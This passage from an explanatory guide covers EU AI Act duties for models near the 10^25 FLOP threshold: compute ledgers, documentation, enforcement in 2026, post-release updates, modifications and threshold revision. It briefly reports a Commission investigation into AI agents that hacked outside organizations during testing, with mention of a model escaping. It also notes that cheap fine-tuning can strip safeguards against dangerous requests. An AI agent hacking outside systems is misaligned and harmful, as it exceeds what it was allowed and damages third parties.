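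Open-source developers are normally exempt from this documentation, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A company that plans an open release and expects its model to finish near the threshold should therefore write the documentation during training, since reconstructing it later would be much harder if the model unexpectedly crossed the threshold.

Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice record the same kind of information in its Model Documentation Form. They complete the form before the model goes on the market and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Businesses that build on the model can request the parts they need and should normally receive them within 14 days. Article 53 itself sets no retention period, but Article 54 requires the European representative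 of a developer based outside the EU to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after release.

The Code's safety chapter adds two documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out the company's general procedures, including its trigger points and risk tiers. In the Model Report, the company applies these procedures to one model and explains which risks it found, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

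An early release can bring forward the deadline for confirming the framework. If the hypothetical developer notifies the Commission on day 77, it has until day 105 to confirm its framework, but it must also do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. For a release on day 112, it must confirm by day 98, three days before training ends.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must report what other means it uses to comply. The European Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

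| Record | Source | Stage | Recipient | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate, with method and assumptions | Commission guidelines | Before pre-training, then updated | Company files; the notification includes the main points | No period stated |
| Notification | Article 52 | Within two weeks of the crossing or of knowing about it | Commission | No period stated |
| Technical documentation | Article 53 and Annex XI | Up to date throughout the model's life | AI Office, on request | Ten years for the EU representative's copy |
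| Model Documentation Form | Code, transparency chapter | Before release, then updated | AI Office and businesses that build on the model, on request | At least ten years after release |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code, safety chapter | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | At least ten years for the supporting records |
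| Model Report | Code, safety chapter | Before release, then updated | AI Office | At least ten years for the supporting records |
| Serious incident reports | Article 55 and Code | After an incident, in some cases within two days | AI Office | At least five years |
| Report on other means of compliance | Commission guidelines | No date stated | AI Office | No period stated |

The compute ledger isn't in the table because no rule requires one in that form. A developer should still keep it for ten years, since it is the evidence for the compute figure in several of the other records.

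### Who should own the count

The Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. These responsibilities concern the model's risks, but a company can divide responsibility for counting compute in the same way.

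One named person should be responsible for counting training compute. The head of training infrastructure is a good choice because that person can see every job on the cluster and every bill for rented chips. Giving the role to the leader of the reinforcement learning team would create a conflict of interest, because that team wants longer runs and its leader would have to report that the team's own request takes the model over the threshold.

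The owner also needs the authority to delay a training job. If a proposal raises the forecast above 10^25 FLOP, the owner should hold the job until the person responsible for notification, usually in legal or compliance, has seen the proposal and recorded the date. Both people need deputies, because a two-week deadline can pass during a holiday.

Someone outside both teams, such as an internal auditor, should recalculate a sample of jobs and compare the ledger with the bills. The board or one of its committees should see the forecast before approving a training budget that could take a model over the threshold. In a small company one person may fill several of these roles, but nobody should audit their own count.

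It also helps to keep a short log of every change to the forecast, with the date, the reason and who knew about it. If the Commission later asks when the company learned of the threshold crossing, staff can answer from the log instead of searching old messages.

### How a regulator could check the figure

Chip-hours are the obvious record to start with, because a cloud company's invoices record them independently of the developer. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about 2.8 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that used fewer H100-hours than that, and no faster number format, cannot have crossed the threshold.

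Above that level, the result depends on utilisation. The invented model's ledger shows 11.6 million chip-hours. That is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.5 × 10^25 at 60%, so an inspector with only the invoices couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The actual average is about 26%, which is low because generating text uses the chips inefficiently.

Energy is a rougher measure, since the inspector has to convert it into chip-hours first. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the invented model's jobs use about 16 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who assumed 1.2 or 1.6 kilowatts would calculate 13.5 or 10.2 million chip-hours, and would still have to guess the utilisation. Electricity meters are more useful for finding a large cluster missing from the developer's records. The energy figure in the technical documentation may not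 be an independent check, because Annex XI lets a developer that hasn't measured its energy use estimate it from the computing resources used.

Estimates by outsiders cover a similarly wide range. Even Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by up to a factor of three, so they could reveal that a declared total is ten times too low, but not whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

The Commission can check a developer's compute figure better by asking for its records. It could multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, which gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model's pre-training. This would catch an arithmetic mistake but miss the compute used for synthetic data and rollouts, which make up more than a fifth of the total. To check those, an inspector would need the job ledger, the invoices and a test of the chips' actual utilisation. With all three,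 the invented developer could explain its pre-training figure to within 2%, and most of the remaining disagreement would be about which jobs to count.

An inspector also has to know which of the Commission's two totals a document contains. The narrower total includes only the compute used for parameter updates, and for the invented model it is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wrongly believed its model was below the threshold might enter this number in its documentation, and an inspector couldn't tell from the number alone that the model had crossed the threshold.

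A discrepancy doesn't prove that the developer acted carelessly, since an estimate can be within the 30% margin and still miss that a run crossed the threshold. Whether the developer should pay a fine would depend on what it knew and how closely it had monitored the run.

Compute jobs that appear in no record are the hardest to find. An employee may be the only person able to report them, and according to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers. Systematic inspections would take many staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and they also have to assess risk reports and test models.

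### The first information requests

The AI Office began its enforcement in August 2026 by asking companies for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. This fits Mätzler's date for the first requests but not Mondaq's later date.

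The requests covered two subjects. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received this second set, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for both subjects together. The Commission hasn't published the companies' names. A company that ignores a request or answers it inaccurately can face the same maximum fine as for other breaches of these rules.

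None of these accounts lists training compute as a subject of the requests. But Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A developer whose model is just below the threshold should therefore be ready to show how it determined this.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission announced in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. These tests measure ability, so they can't confirm a compute figure, but they could reveal a model that performs like the leading ones despite a low declared total. The Commission could then designate that model. Access may be a problem, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months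 to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls.

The Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, however, notes that the Commission had only requested information, and had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

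These incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replies in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends and must assess risks from the moment the model crosses the threshold. The official may have meant only that the Commission won't intervene in ordinary tests. If a court adopted the lawyers' narrower view, the duties during training would be in doubt, and possibly the early notification too. Until a court decides, a developer that plans to release its model in Europe takes a considerable risk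 by treating training as outside the law.

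## After release: further training, changes by others and moving thresholds

The AI Act covers a model once it is on the market, even on the lawyers' narrow reading. The developer has to keep counting compute after release, because everything it later does to the model is part of the same lifecycle. Customers and other companies can train the model further or give it new tools, and the threshold may change.

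### Small updates add up

Suppose the developer of the invented model had kept to its original plan and released the model at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Every three months it runs a short round of reinforcement learning to fix weaknesses that users have reported. In each round the model generates 400 billion tokens of rollouts and learns from half of them:

2 × 120 billion × 400 billion + 6 × 120 billion × 200 billion = 0.24 × 10^24 FLOP

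The first two rounds bring the total to 9.88 × 10^24. The third brings it to 10.12 × 10^24, and the model crosses the threshold nine months after release. Each round adds less than 3% to the total, so the team may not consider any of them a major training run.

The developer may have to notify the Commission long before the third round. If managers approve a full year of updates on release day, the forecast is already 10.36 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer can foresee that the model will cross the threshold. Whoever is responsible for the compute count should therefore see the plan for updates as well as the individual jobs.

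The Commission's guidelines count these updates towards cumulative compute. The Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", which could be read to exclude everything after release. But that reading would let a developer release a half-trained model and finish the training afterwards without counting it. Each updated version is also trained before its own release, so counting that training is consistent with the recital's wording.

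Answering customers' requests takes compute too, but this doesn't normally count towards the threshold, because it doesn't improve the model. If customers generated a trillion tokens a day with the invented model, that would take 0.24 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough to cross the threshold within three days of release if it counted. It is less clear whether this compute counts if the developer later trains on the answers. They are private, machine-generated text, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them, but the developer would have generated them anyway. The annex doesn't discuss this case. A developer that records how many tokens from customers' conversations go into training can calculate the total with and without the compute used to generate them.

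Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle, which suggests that it also covers later updates.

### Changes that require a new assessment

Some changes make a model more dangerous without further training. The Code of Practice covers these changes in its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must repeat the full risk assessment and update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

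More post-training can be grounds for a fresh assessment. So can access to new tools or more computation for each task, if it materially changes what the model can do. Other possible grounds are that customers start using the model in a very different way, or that a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one. New test methods can also require a fresh assessment if they show that the old results were wrong.

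After its extended training, the invented model scored 57% in the specialists' hacking tests, just below the 60% threshold for the next risk tier. Suppose that after release the developer gives it a web browser and lets it work on a task for a day instead of an hour, and its score rises to 66%. The model is now in the next tier, although the compute ledger hasn't changed. The developer therefore needs to record the model's tools and time limits as well as its compute.

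For a deliberate change like this one, signatories must finish the assessment and update the report before they offer the new version. If the update is needed for another reason, such as an incident, they have a "reasonable amount of time". Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month.

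The six-month update is useful because small changes can accumulate. If three model updates each raise the hacking score by 4 points, a developer might consider each one immaterial and miss a rise of 12 points. The developer should compare every new version with the last one it fully assessed.

The developer also has to look for signs of danger in how people use the model. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and monitoring known malware and public forums. Signatories must generally give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators may bring out abilities that the developer's own tests missed.

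### Models as safe as one already assessed

Companies often release cheaper or faster variants of a model, and testing each one from scratch would be wasteful. The Code lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each systemic risk.

Unless the reference model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, it must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models, and have no other reason to think the risks are unacceptable.

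The new model has to meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on light benchmarks of general ability and the particular risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

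A model that qualifies doesn't need tests by independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. The signatory still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

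This route suits a compressed version of an existing model better than an update meant to improve it. Measurement error also limits its use. In the invented model's set of 200 exercises, chance can move a score by 7 points, so the developer can't conclude from scores of 46% for the reference model and 45% for the new one that the new model is no better at hacking. It would need more exercises or a wider safety margin. Using models from before July 2025 as references is the weakest part of the rule, because some of them were never assessed under the Code.

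### When another company modifies the model

Many companies train an existing model further for their own purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the "provider" of the modified model, with a developer's legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

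If the developer publishes the parameters of the invented model after training it with 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third limit is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed it by ordinary training, another company would have to train the model on about 4.9 trillion tokens, roughly half as many as in the original pre-training. This would take about 25 days on the 4,096 chips used for pre-training. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes only 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-thousandth of the limit.

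A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually added about 1%. One obstacle is data, since hardly any company has trillions of tokens of specialist text. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning could change this, because the model generates its own training material, so a shortage of text no longer limits the run.

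A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

**Dangerous changes that take little compute.** The criterion works poorly for modifications that remove safeguards. Training the invented model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or a 500,000th of the limit, but it could greatly increase the risk. The Code addresses this by requiring the original developer to make safeguards robust enough against such fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. This is hard to achieve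 for a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

**Models just below the threshold.** Suppose the developer had released the invented model at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company had then done the extra 1.2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only parameter updates, which took about 7.6 × 10^24, so the limit is 2.5 × 10^24 and the second company stays below it. The first company doesn't have to count training that someone else did on their own account. Neither company therefore has to report the model under the compute rules, even though its training took 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the change was significant despite the low figure, since the criterion is only indicative.

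If the second company can't find out how much compute went into the same original model, the substitute applies and the company's limit falls by a factor of about 75, from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It would reach that limit by training on 46 billion tokens, which is realistic for a large project. A company planning such a project should therefore ask the original developer how much compute went into the model and whether the model has systemic risk.

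Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. According to the guidelines, control over the parameters may be important in deciding who made the modification, so the customers' training could count as the developer's own. If 10,000 customers each trained the invented model on 100 million tokens, the jobs would take 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The guidelines don't explain whether the compute for separate customers' versions should be added together, but a developer that offers such a service should at least log the number of tokens used in each job.

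### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It examined the large developers' models directly. To find models from lesser-known companies, it looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weaker models known to have passed 10^25, such as Inflection-2. This method can miss models whose developers never published scores, and it is uncertain near the threshold because it relies on outside estimates of compute.

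The number has probably risen a great deal since then, as Bertuzzi (2026) expected in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that it will reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Extending current trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A higher fixed threshold would therefore only postpone the problem. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, the new one would soon cover about as many models as the old one did in mid-2025. This is consistent with training compute growing fourfold a year, since a tenfold increase then takes about 20 months.

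### Whether to raise the threshold

Article 51 allows the Commission to raise or lower the figure by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three, so developers would usually have some warning.

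France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter want it revised for a different reason. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. In their view, the Act's definition of systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models, and a threshold that suited a handful of models in 2024 will soon cover many that are far from the frontier.

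The number of models also matters for enforcement, because each additional Model Report takes up the AI Office's staff time. The office has roughly 40 safety staff, while the drafters asked for 100.

The rules already reduce the burden on smaller firms somewhat. Small companies that sign the Code can give less detail in their reports, and a developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. But the drafters want a faster and more reliable way to contest the presumption, and Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support one. This would help developers of harmless models without automatically excluding a dangerous model, which a higher threshold might do.

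The best reason not to raise the threshold is that capable models need less and less compute. Under a threshold of 10^26, a developer could use 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took before it had to notify anyone. Sara Hooker's evidence on small models and the distillation loophole described by Casper and colleagues also support this argument, though neither Hooker nor Casper and colleagues were writing about this proposal.

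A threshold based on capabilities could exempt weak models and also catch efficient ones. The drafters suggest exploring such thresholds, and OpenAI's perplexity proposal is one candidate, though it isn't specific to the EU. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a better measure than compute alone because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

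Perplexity can miss much of the progress made in post-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values in the same figures, although they were almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from post-training. A perplexity threshold would have treated the two models almost alike. Tests of particular abilities would distinguish them, but a regulator would have to keep replacing those tests as models improved. The most workable option is probably to raise the compute threshold and add a capability indicator that also covers models below it.

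### The position in December 2026

The Commission has considered a revision for well over a year and planned to brief member states on it in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note from February that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gives lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which makes a capability indicator less likely in the near future. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

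The scientific panel, whose members took office in June, held its second regular meeting on 23 November. The AI Office told the panel about its first enforcement actions, and members discussed their initial work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and could propose further topics. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't mention the compute threshold. The work on evaluations may eventually help the Commission define a capability indicator, but nothing in the account suggests that one is close.

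None of these accounts reports a delegated act, so the threshold was apparently still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. Developers should check the threshold in the EU's Official Journal before each large run, because the Commission had listed a review for that year.

### A ledger that can handle a new threshold

A developer that stores only a model's final compute total can check it against a new threshold, but can't recalculate it under a new counting rule. The Commission says its list of excluded compute may change as technology evolves. The ledger should therefore also record jobs that don't count today and label each by the kind of work. Here is how several possible changes would affect the invented model, which finished at 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP. None of them is an official proposal.

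| Possible change | Record needed | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises to 10^26 | Total compute | 10.6 × 10^24, below the threshold |
| The threshold falls to 5 × 10^24 | Totals for all models still on the market | 10.6 × 10^24, above the threshold |
| The training of teacher models counts | The teacher's identity and training compute | 40.6 × 10^24, if the teacher took 30 × 10^24 |
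| Reinforcement learning counts five times | Separate entries for each stage | 17.8 × 10^24 |
| A benchmark score supplements compute | Saved parameters, test settings and earlier scores | Depends on the test |

Only the first change would take the model out of the presumption, and even then the Commission could still designate it.

A developer needs to keep the same records for old models as for new ones. If a delegated act lowered the threshold, every model still on the market could be affected at once, and the developer might have only two weeks after the act took effect to notify the Commission. The developer should recalculate all its totals as soon as a draft of the act appears.

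To run a new benchmark, the developer would need the model itself. The invented model's parameters take up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so keeping a copy of every released version costs little. The developer should also save the software and tools it used for testing, because a score obtained with different tools can't be compared with the original.
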